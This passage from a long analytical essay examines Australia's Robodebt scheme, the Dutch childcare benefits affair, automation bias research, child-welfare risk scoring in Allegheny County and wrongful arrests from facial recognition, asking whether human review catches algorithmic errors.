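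The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 could have exposed the problem. When the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services about the legal basis for averaging, officials at first withheld the 2014 advice. Meanwhile, they obtained new advice that defended averaging as a last resort. The Commission later called this new advice wrong. When officials handed over the old advice, they falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted its plans to meet the concerns. The head of Social Services then assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme was lawful, without checking whether his department held advice on the question.

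Glenn's report did not examine whether averaging was lawful. It found the debts accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, an averaged debt counts as accurate whenever the person hasn't replied, however wrong it is. Both departments later cited the report to defend the scheme. The Ombudsman had depended on the departments for evidence about their own conduct, so the outside check became another stage that relied on what an earlier stage passed on.

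Murphy took a milder view of the officials than the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme did. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but found little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew it was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" was a better explanation than a conspiracy. But Murphy was deciding in 2021 whether a settlement was fair, and there had been no trial. The Commission later heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. Its findings are therefore better evidence of who knew what, although it had to infer some people's motives from emails and from what they failed to do.

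### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. By the end of May 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. In one of them, on 8 March 2017, Professor Terry Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told Human Services to use its legal powers to get the person's fortnightly salary records and start again. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal. The department accepted the result in that case but kept averaging in others.

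The department could disregard rulings against averaging because each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits, so other recipients could not cite them, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them. Some members still accepted averaging, which the department treated as a reason to disregard those who did not. The department also had no system for identifying rulings that cast doubt on the whole scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended publishing significant rulings of this kind.

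An appeal to a court could have settled publicly, and for everyone, whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services dropped an appeal against a May 2018 tribunal decision after a government lawyer warned that the case would draw attention to the scheme's legality. The same year, it obtained and paid for a law firm's draft advice on averaging but never had the advice finalized. Tribunal review could correct the debts of people who persisted, but it didn't help those who had already paid or given up, and the method that produced the debts stayed in use.

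Two recipients, Ms Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged averaging in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt within days of her application and kept trying to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave an opinion that undermined the scheme. Eight weeks later the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone, and on 27 November the government conceded Amato's case.

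### A failure of automation or of administration?

The Royal Commission partly supported those who blame automation, calling the removal of people from the process at the outset "a key factor in the harm it did". Under the earlier system, officers had to spend time on each mismatch and could investigate only about 20,000 a year, which incidentally limited how many people a bad method could affect. The online system sent debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, although it ran for only part of that year.

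The chronology suggests that the main fault was in law and administration. From July 2015, more than a year before the full online system started, staff applied the new approach by hand to about 100,000 mismatches. The fully automated version ran from September 2016 until early 2017, when the government responded to public criticism by requiring a manual step before anyone calculated a debt from averages. The scheme then continued for more than two and a half years. Between 2017–18 and 2019–20, officials still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations, although the department had always defended it as a last resort. The manual step did little good because the staff doing it had the same tax data and followed the same rule.

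The online system was supposed to handle most reviews. When it failed to do so, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to keep up the scale of the scheme. Automation had made it easy to accuse people, but officials had decided to treat their silence as proof, and clerks could apply that rule as well as a computer could.

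## What happened at each stage of the Dutch childcare benefits affair?

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair did not centre on a faulty calculation. Officials suspected parents for several reasons, such as a computer's risk score, a tip from an ex-partner or the use of a childcare agency that officials distrusted. Most of the damage came from the rules that officials applied afterwards.

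The Netherlands introduced the childcare allowance in 2005 to pay part of the cost of childcare, and parents on low incomes get the most. The tax administration pays it in monthly advances based on parents' expected income and hours of care, then works out the correct amount after the end of the year. A parent who reports a pay rise late will have received too much without being dishonest. Until 2011 the computers could check claims only afterwards, sometimes five years later.

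*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report from the first of two parliamentary inquiries into the affair, describes how the government rejected advice in 2004 to add a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The government thought the benefits department had to operate like a machine because it had so many payments to make. In 2013, politicians demanded tougher action in response to news that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The department received an extra €25 million for checks and had to earn that amount back every year by reducing incorrect payments.

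### The risk score and the manual check

From 2014 to 2019 a learned model gave a score between 0 and 1 to every new application for housing or childcare benefit and every change to an existing one. The average score was 0.05. The accounting firm PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), a study of how officials used the scores, explains that the highest-scoring applications went to a team for manual checks each month. The model selected as many applications as the team had time to check, with no fixed threshold, so a parent's chance of a check depended partly on staffing.

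The team could approve a harmless-looking application without investigating it. Its members knew that the application's risk score was high, but they couldn't see the score itself or the reasons for it. After interviewing several employees, PwC concluded that colleagues may have searched parents' documents especially hard to confirm the score. These checks used evidence from outside the model, which is better than copying a flag, but someone who expects a mistake may read the same payslip differently.

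The table shows what happened to the selected applications. The percentages are shares of all those selected.

| | Housing benefit | Childcare benefit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 66,828 | 26,054 | 92,882 |
| Investigated | 55,572 (83%) | 20,650 (79%) | 76,222 (82%) |
| Corrected downward | 45,255 (68%) | 16,336 (63%) | 61,591 (66%) |
| Corrected upward | 4,115 (6%) | 1,814 (7%) | 5,929 (6%) |
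| Later entry in the fraud signals database | 515 (0.8%) | 1,208 (4.6%) | 1,723 (1.9%) |
| Later label of intent or gross negligence | 599 (0.9%) | 2,751 (10.6%) | 3,350 (3.6%) |

PwC counts the downward corrections as a benefit to parents, who would otherwise have had to repay the money later. This is partly fair, since a lower advance does less harm than a debt. But a correction is not evidence of fraud, and the high share of corrections doesn't show that the model worked well, because nobody knows how many corrections the same team would have made to applications picked at random. The department began to sample low-scoring applications in 2015 but stopped the next year because it was too much work.

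Selected applications for the two benefits were corrected downward about equally often, but the label of intent or gross negligence followed almost 12 times as often for childcare. Differences in the flag's accuracy are unlikely to explain this gap. A more likely reason is that childcare debts were larger and officials focused on large debts when assigning the label. PwC could not establish whether the labels resulted from the risk selection, because a parent could also receive one for an unrelated debt.

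Officials also used the scores for purposes the model was not built for. In joint projects with other agencies, they used the scores to help choose 107 suspicious addresses, including 56 they chose solely because of a score. The investigations led to a benefit change at 11 of the 107 addresses, or about 10%, compared with 73% for the team's own cases, although the agencies did not investigate every address.

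### Group investigations of childcare agencies

In the summer of 2013 the tax administration set up a team known as CAF to pursue "facilitators", people who organized large-scale benefit fraud. It believed some of them ran childcare agencies. When officials suspected an agency, they could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any parent. The parents then had to prove their entitlement to case workers who, according to the team's weekly reports, thought the parents were unlikely to have acted in good faith.

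Senior officials knew that stopping the allowances of a whole group of parents over suspected fraud would hit innocent people. They assumed that 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong. In 2015 they noted that they should raise this "dilemma" with politicians, but the item later disappeared from their action list. The inquiry found no data behind the 80%. Even if the figure was correct, one family in five was losing its allowance because of somebody else's suspected fraud.

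In the CAF 11 case, officials concluded after consulting investigators and prosecutors that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency, but they still applied the group approach to its parents. In a March 2017 memo, an internal adviser recommended compensating these parents. Managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the full memo until 2020. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families. Even so, the Dutch House of Representatives found that the responsible minister and the head of the tax administration did not realize until June 2019 that officials had wrongly regarded the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters.

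Risk scores played a limited part in these investigations. PwC found them in 41 of 79 preliminary reports on suspected facilitators, which covered more than 9,000 people, but they helped decide what happened next in only three. In two other investigations, officials narrowed a group of 2,220 people to 130 by selecting those who met at least two of six criteria, including a high risk score, an entry in the fraud signals database and involvement in an earlier fraud case. A single old suspicion could have put someone both in the database and in the earlier case, so meeting two criteria did not necessarily mean there were two pieces of evidence against them.

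### The signals database

The tax administration recorded suspicions in a database called FSV from 2013 until February 2020. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) examined what happened to the 9,084 people the benefits department entered in it between 2014 and 2019. PwC read 450 files and extrapolated from them, so most of its figures are estimates, though some are exact counts. PwC did not judge whether the suspicions were justified.

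About 70% of the entries concerned possible fraud. Another 20% were "information requests", and PwC found no reason for the remaining 10%. Most information requests came from the tax administration's own debt collectors, asking about people who had applied for a payment plan or debt relief. Others were people's own questions, objections to decisions, or reports of identity theft. Asking for help could therefore put a person in a fraud database, and in 29% of the information requests officials also ticked a box marked "fraud".

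After investigating, the department concluded that 13% of the 9,084 people had received their benefits lawfully and 64% unlawfully; the outcome for the other 23% is unknown. "Unlawfully" meant only that the person was not entitled to the benefit or had received the wrong amount, so it covered parents who reported a pay rise late. About 4,000 of the roughly 5,800 people with an unlawful finding had no report in their file to explain it. The reports that did exist often showed that officials had revised the original finding in the person's favour, and PwC saw value in having a second official check the case. Files without a report may therefore contain many mistakes that such a check would have caught.

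Evidence people sent in did not always reach a decision-maker. About 2,300 people supplied documents, and some 500 never received a reply. The true number is probably higher, because other people said they had sent documents that the department had no record of. In about 250 cases, officials stopped a benefit on the day they made the database entry, without any investigation. About half of these cases date from after 2016, although the department had announced a different policy that year.

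Almost half of the people in the database (4,343) were also on a monitoring list, where they stayed for 4.8 years on average. An official manually checked every application or change they submitted, which the computer would otherwise have processed almost at once. The check took more than 30 days for 3,849 people and more than a year for 308. A separate exclusion list stopped the department from issuing a final decision, and 4,269 people spent over a year on it without knowing whether they could keep their money.

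About 400 of the 1,200 people whom investigators cleared remained on the monitoring list. Nobody updated the list to show that they had been cleared, so their next application came under suspicion again. The database had the same defect, as the department deleted the entries of only 21 of the 9,084 people. In the early years, about 4,500 employees across the tax administration could read the database.

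### The all-or-nothing rule

If officials found a mistake in a parent's paperwork, they usually reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. The allowance covers €9,000, and the parent should pay the other €1,000 but pays only €600. A proportionate rule would reduce the allowance by 4%, or €360, because 4% of the costs remain unpaid. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay all €9,000, although that money has already gone to the childcare agency.

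A missing signature could have the same result. So could a contract that omitted the hourly rate, the number of hours or the duration, because the courts held that such a contract was invalid. Parents also had to pay their share during the year or shortly afterwards. One court upheld full repayment for 2008 and 2009 because the parent had not paid the contributions for those years until 2013. The courts regularly made exceptions only for very small differences, such as rounding differences.

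The law did not explicitly require any of this. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could reduce the allowance to zero when a parent had paid no contribution. The lawyer replied that it could reduce the allowance without cutting it to zero and should consider each case individually, but that the strict reading was "arguable". The department chose the strict reading and defended it in court. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted it.

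The court's approval then made the department's choice look like a legal obligation. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister in charge of benefits, wanted the parents at the agency De Appelbloesem to pay only their missing contributions. After a new ruling that December, his officials told him that full recovery was the only legal option, and he gave in. Two years later, tax officials proposed to the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for the policy, that they reclaim only unpaid contributions, but officials there did not want a change. Full recovery remained the rule until 23 October 2019, when the Council of State reversed its interpretation of the law, which it could have read differently from the start.

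### The label and the debt collectors

A parent who could not repay a debt at once could spread it over 24 equal monthly payments. For the €9,000 debt in the example, that is €375 a month. Parents who could not afford this could ask for a personal plan, which based the payments on their means. After two years the tax administration stopped demanding the rest, but for another three years it could still deduct money from benefits and tax refunds.

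Officials refused a personal plan if they thought the debt resulted from intent or gross negligence. Parents labelled this way who missed payments on the standard plan could lose their car or their home. The label could also keep them out of voluntary debt relief, which requires the consent of every creditor.

The tax administration made two separate judgements about intent and gross negligence. One was about the claim itself and could lead to a fine of 25% of the amount for gross negligence or 50% for intent. The other was about whether the parent was to blame for the debt, and it decided whether they could have a personal payment plan. PwC found that officials treated the two judgements as the same, although the law set different criteria for each. An official who wanted to impose a fine had to write a memo, which a second official was normally supposed to check, but many refusals of a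 payment plan involved no second official.

Yet the refusal, which had a weaker check than the fine, could easily cost a parent more. Suppose the parent in the example can afford €100 a month. Under a personal plan, the parent would pay €2,400, and the collectors would no longer demand the remaining €6,600. With the label, the parent owes the full €9,000. A fine for gross negligence would add only €2,250. Deductions from later benefits would narrow the gap.

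The thresholds for the label changed several times. The Belastingdienst's *Onderzoeksrapport ADR* (2021), a letter to parliament about an investigation by the government's auditors, gives the main rules:

| Period | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2012 to early February 2016 | Officials gave the label even for some debts under €1,500, and hardly any evidence for these decisions survives |
| 10 to 22 February 2016 | Automatic label for childcare debts above €3,000 in a year and for other benefit debts of €5,000 or more |
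| 23 February 2016 to 13 August 2017 | Officials considered the label only for debts above €10,000 per benefit and year, and allowed a personal plan below that |
| From November 2019 | With few exceptions, officials no longer considered the label when someone asked for a personal plan |

The automatic €3,000 rule that Amnesty International describes lasted only twelve days. In that time 990 people received the label, 920 of them without any assessment of their case. The rule's sole purpose was to keep the collectors' workload manageable. Many of the staff handling these requests were new or temporary and knew little about debt collection.

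Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. A common reason was that a parent had been late to report the end of childcare. A later random check found that the label was unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record a reason or to tell the parents what it was, so it does not show that 94% of the parents were honest. It does show that the tax administration could seldom justify a decision that could keep a family in poverty for years.

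*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) says that an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters. The number fits the official range, but the description overstates the algorithm's role. Only 3,350 of the applications the model selected were followed by a label. Even if each belonged to a different person, they would account for about 13% of the people with one. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, and the model's scores also had some influence on group investigations, but most labelled parents probably came under suspicion in another way.

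The benefits department ticked the "1x1" box in the signals database to send a case of possible fraud to a special collection team, but debt collectors misread the tick as proof of fraud. PwC found the tick for 4,108 of the 9,084 people (45%). It was much more common for childcare benefit (57%) than for housing benefit (21%). From 2017, collectors were supposed to ask the benefits department whether a parent was to blame for a debt. When they were busy, they sometimes checked the database themselves instead, and a tick could be enough for a refusal.

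About 1,000 people with the mark applied for a personal plan or debt relief and did not get it. PwC thought it realistic that the mark was the reason in a number of these cases, but it could not fully prove this, and some people may have been ineligible for other reasons. The letter about the auditors' investigation contains firmer evidence that collectors treated flags as proof. Until March 2020, staff had a written instruction to refuse debt relief for any debt above €10,000 if the database contained a fraud report about the person, with no requirement to check what had become of the report.

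### Did the risk model discriminate?

The model gave higher scores to people without Dutch citizenship, which Amnesty International calls racial profiling. The Dutch data protection authority also found that the use of nationality was discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

PwC concluded in 2023 that the scores had not directly caused anyone's benefit to be corrected or stopped, but had helped to determine whom officials checked. PwC did not examine how the model arrived at its scores. A program that only chooses whom to check can still discriminate. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents, and 10% of each group have made a mistake in their paperwork. Officials check 5% of the Dutch parents and 20% of the foreign ones, and find every mistake in the files they open. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an average of 5 Dutch parents and 20 foreign parents will have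 to repay a full year's allowance. Every correction follows the rules, and officials correct about 10% of the files they check in both groups, so comparing correction rates would not expose the unequal treatment.

The two organisations also differ on what happened when the model selected someone. Amnesty International writes that parents had their benefits suspended, whereas PwC writes that the new application or change was delayed until the check was finished. A delay is milder than a suspension for a parent who already receives an allowance, but a first-time applicant receives no money under either account.

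Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the affair. A person's origin could also influence officials through the signals database. PwC's earlier study estimated that about 500 entries in the database contained sensitive details such as a person's ethnicity or nationality, medical information or criminal record.

### A system-safety analysis

Engineers who study accidents often find that every part worked as intended and that the accident arose from how the parts interacted. Enbergs and colleagues applied a method from this field, systems-theoretic process analysis, to the Dutch tax administration. The method examines who controls each process, what information they receive and how their actions affect one another. The researchers identified three problems that safety engineers know from other systems.

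One problem was a lack of coordination, as several divisions could add and change signals in the same database and each followed its own procedures. A case worker could not tell who had entered a signal or acted on it. PwC's findings support this, since the database kept no log of changes and a complete picture of one person's case required information from about ten computer systems.

Enbergs and colleagues describe the misunderstanding of the "1x1" mark as a mismatch between mental models, which are people's ideas of how a system works. Neither the benefits department nor the debt collectors received feedback that would have exposed the difference. Better training for the collectors or a box labelled "not yet investigated" might have helped.

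The last problem was a runaway feedback loop around the monitoring list. Risk models flagged any signal about a person on the list and sent it to a case worker, so people on the list faced more checks and had more chances to be found at fault. Even if each check is fairly careful, the chance of at least one wrong finding grows with the number of checks. The risk models also learned from the list, so they could start to flag similar people who were not on it.

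This part of the analysis is plausible, but Enbergs and colleagues do not measure how much the loop changed the scores. As far as PwC could establish in 2021, the signals database and the risk model did not feed directly into each other, so any loop had to run through the monitoring list or through the examples of incorrect applications that staff added to the training data. PwC also found that the number of people the model selected depended on staffing and fell in 2018 and 2019. The loop could therefore have changed which people the model picked, but it could not by itself have increased their number without limit.

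### What the parliamentary inquiries found

The 2020 inquiry blamed all three branches of the state. The legislature had passed a rigid law without a hardship clause. The administration had treated parents as a group and often mistaken errors for fraud. The courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals and had for years refused to consider whether full repayment was proportionate. These failures were connected, because each branch could blame another. Tax officials said that only a change in the law could soften the repayment rule, but they never gave ministers a concrete proposal for one. Ministers saw the complaints they received as isolated cases, and parents who went to court usually lost.

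The inquiry is less conclusive about what individual ministers knew. Several testified that officials had kept information from them, and two compared the tax administration to a "layer of loam" through which information did not pass. The documents partly support this testimony, since they contain little sign that officials forcefully raised the alarm, though the ministers had an obvious interest in saying so. The House had also told the inquiry to leave out blacklists, risk profiles and the role of junior officials. *Unprecedented injustice* therefore covers the all-or-nothing rule much better than the algorithm.

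The government resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the report appeared. A second, broader inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives held 40 public hearings and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in 2024. It criticized parliament more sharply than the first inquiry had, because members had pushed for a tough fraud policy, approved poor laws and failed to repair them. It also found that the requirement to recover money had encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none.

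The second inquiry concluded that the government had made the harm worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. PwC's 2023 study gives only limited support for this in the case of the childcare model. The department used the scores in some joint projects, but employees said it refused outside requests for them. PwC could not rule out wider sharing, because nobody had recorded individual requests and its investigators did not search employees' personal mailboxes. But the inquiry was judging the government's use of data against fraud in general, and the signals database shows how much damage sharing a suspicion could do, even without a score.

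## Why do human reviewers often fail to catch a machine's mistake?

In both Australia and the Netherlands, people checked many results before the government acted on them but still missed errors, partly because they had little evidence to check the results against. The Australian staff had the same tax data as the computer, and the Dutch debt collectors sometimes had only a tick in a box. But people also miss a machine's mistakes even when they have the evidence to find them.

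### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead an official to penalize someone the machine wrongly flagged, or to overlook a problem the machine missed. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

Automation bias is often less common in experiments than its reputation suggests. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Incorrect advice swayed 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

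In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The researchers looked at whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But an expert could make this mistake only when the first estimate was right and the advice was wrong. The 560 assessments include other cases, so the chance of giving in to wrong advice was higher than 7%.

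These rates are still well below the rate of one half in the earlier example of an investigator who copies flags, but even occasional copying did a lot of harm in that example.

Results on automation bias differ greatly depending on who takes part in the experiment. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and three other studies of such experts found only weak signs of it. This is encouraging for skilled reviewers who care about the result, but an official with a long queue of files and a daily target may have more in common with the online workers.

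### Advice that fits a stereotype

People also follow advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional judgement. Officers with good judgement could therefore reject faulty advice, but a fair system would do little to correct prejudiced officers.

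Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for it by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they tended to follow it when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The pattern did not appear among civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, possibly because the affair had made them more alert to discrimination.

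Selective adherence can make the results of an even-handed program unfair. Suppose a program wrongly flags 100 people from each of two groups. If officials accept 20 flags in one group and 40 in the other without checking them, the second group faces twice as many unchecked false accusations.

### Missing reasons, lack of time and fear of blame

A reviewer who sees only a score doesn't know what to check. The Dutch team that checked high-risk applications had even less information. Having the program explain its output often doesn't help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Explanations also had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust.

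Language models may make this problem worse because they can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that such explanations make advice seem more credible, though it doesn't test this on reviewers. There is better evidence that the models influence what people think. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. An official who asks a chatbot to draft a finding may therefore review the draft with opinions the chatbot has already influenced.

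Time pressure may matter less than the effort of disagreeing. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. Their estimates did appear to be further off when they gave in under pressure, but with only 38 such cases this is a weak result. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes, participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Many offices create the same imbalance by letting staff accept a flag with a click but asking for a written justification if they reject it. A person who must approve every action of an AI agent may face this imbalance dozens of times a day.

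Officials also risk more blame for overruling a flag than for following it. An official who clears a flagged person will have to explain the decision if that person later turns out to be guilty, whereas one who follows a false flag can blame the computer. But fear of blame does not always make people follow the machine. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. One plausible reason is that a judge who releases someone may be blamed for a later crime, while nobody can show that a detained person would have behaved well. Fear of blame therefore seems to push people towards the harsher decision, which is the wrong one when the machine has raised a false alarm.

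### Screeners who corrected wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from county records. At the highest risk levels, they investigate unless a supervisor approves an exception.

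For more than a year, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of real figures. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. The data cover 11,802 reports in which screeners had a choice.

Screeners treated cases with the same displayed score differently, which suggests they were not following the score blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results supported their choices, since more than half of the investigations into underscored cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

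The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Below the top range, an inflated score made no clear difference to how often they investigated. They investigated 66% of all cases the program marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake. These mistaken markings are the closest equivalent to a false fraud flag, though some of the families may have needed a visit for other reasons, since the office investigated about 45% of reports overall.

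The study has other limits. Most wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the "right" score was only what the program would have calculated from correct data. Some scores also differed because the records changed after the call, for instance when officials identified a different person as the perpetrator. In those cases a screener could appear to correct an error that did not exist at the time of the call.

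De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the screeners' success mainly to their access to other evidence. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They also had time to look and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The program did not explain its scores, which may have helped. An explanation with obviously wrong figures could have revealed the error, but a neat summary could have discouraged them from opening the records.

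*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers followed the algorithm's scores more closely than senior colleagues who had once worked without such scores. As those colleagues retire, an office may lose the people best able to notice a fault.

### What the screeners did to racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed and interviewed 13 of the county's screeners and supervisors. One screener wanted to dismiss a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have served no purpose. Several thought the program scored families too high if they had used many public services, simply because the county held more records on them. Screeners also discussed doubtful cases with each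 other and shared what they knew about a family, not just a verdict, which makes the cascades described earlier less likely.

The researchers also compared the screeners' decisions with what the program would have done alone if the county had investigated every score of 15 or more. They originally reported that the screeners had cut the gap between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, published corrected figures:

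| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the program | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Program alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the program | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners corrected errors. If they had ignored the program in 60% of cases and tossed a coin instead, the gap would also have fallen to about 7 points. Accuracy would be a better test, but the results are inconclusive. The program alone was right more often than the screeners in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less often in the corrected one (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

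Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the program to decide alone. They use data from 2010 to 2020 to compare screening before and after the county introduced the program. Before the program, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the program reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the gap in how often children were taken from their homes within three months. The effects were concentrated among high-risk cases, where the default was to investigate.

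Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the program, so they have an interest in the result, but a field experiment elsewhere supports it. *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children, although Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4% of the children in that agency's cases were Black. People can therefore correct a program's errors while the program corrects some of theirs. The faulty scores are much clearer evidence that people corrected the program than the racial gap is.

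### When a wrong match influences the witness

A careful reviewer can still miss a machine's mistake if it has already affected the evidence. Police use facial recognition to search a database of photographs for the people who look most like a suspect in a picture, often one from a security camera. Officers may then show a witness a photo line-up that includes one of these people. If the witness picks that person, the police seem to have two independent reasons for an arrest.

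If a program selects a suspect for looking like the culprit and the match is wrong, the innocent suspect probably resembles the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up does. A witness is therefore likely to repeat the program's mistake. Their errors are correlated even if the witness knows nothing about the match.

An example with invented figures shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a quarter of suspects are guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the police found their suspects without relying on appearance, the witness might pick an innocent one only 5% of the time. A suspect the witness picked would then have an 80% chance of being guilty. If a face search supplied the suspects, the witness might pick an innocent one 40% of the time, and that chance would fall to 33%.

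In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a theft of watches from a shop, in the first known wrongful arrest in the United States based on a false facial recognition match. A search had matched an image from the shop's camera to his old driving-licence photo, and the police included that photo in a line-up. They showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams, but she had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same camera footage. Her choice added almost no evidence because she, like the program, was comparing the shop's footage with the licence photo. Green writes that the arrest was due solely to the match, which is right in substance, although the police formally had her identification too.

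CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The true number is probably higher, since the public usually learns of such an arrest only when someone sues or talks to a reporter. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had no evidence to support the match.

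Courts have begun to object to arrests that rest on a face recognition match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective over his arrest for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's own department allowed officers to use matches only as leads. The ruling gives police a reason to look for more evidence, but a line-up could formally satisfy it while adding little, because a line-up also depends on the suspect's face. Prosecutors dropped the case against Osorio after he gave them useful evidence that did not depend on his face, by showing that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

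### Does human oversight make faulty tools acceptable?

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve every result. Others rely on the discretion of the person in charge. The most demanding documents call for "meaningful" oversight, under which reviewers must be able to override the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

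Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it expects better predictions than its staff can make, and then asks the same staff to spot the bad ones. This can be harder than making the predictions without the algorithm. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Green's second argument is that promising oversight can do harm by making a faulty tool look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green sees a contradiction in this ruling. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's doubts about its quality.

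Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who act on a system's output. After Williams's arrest, the technology companies blamed the police for misusing the match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use it.

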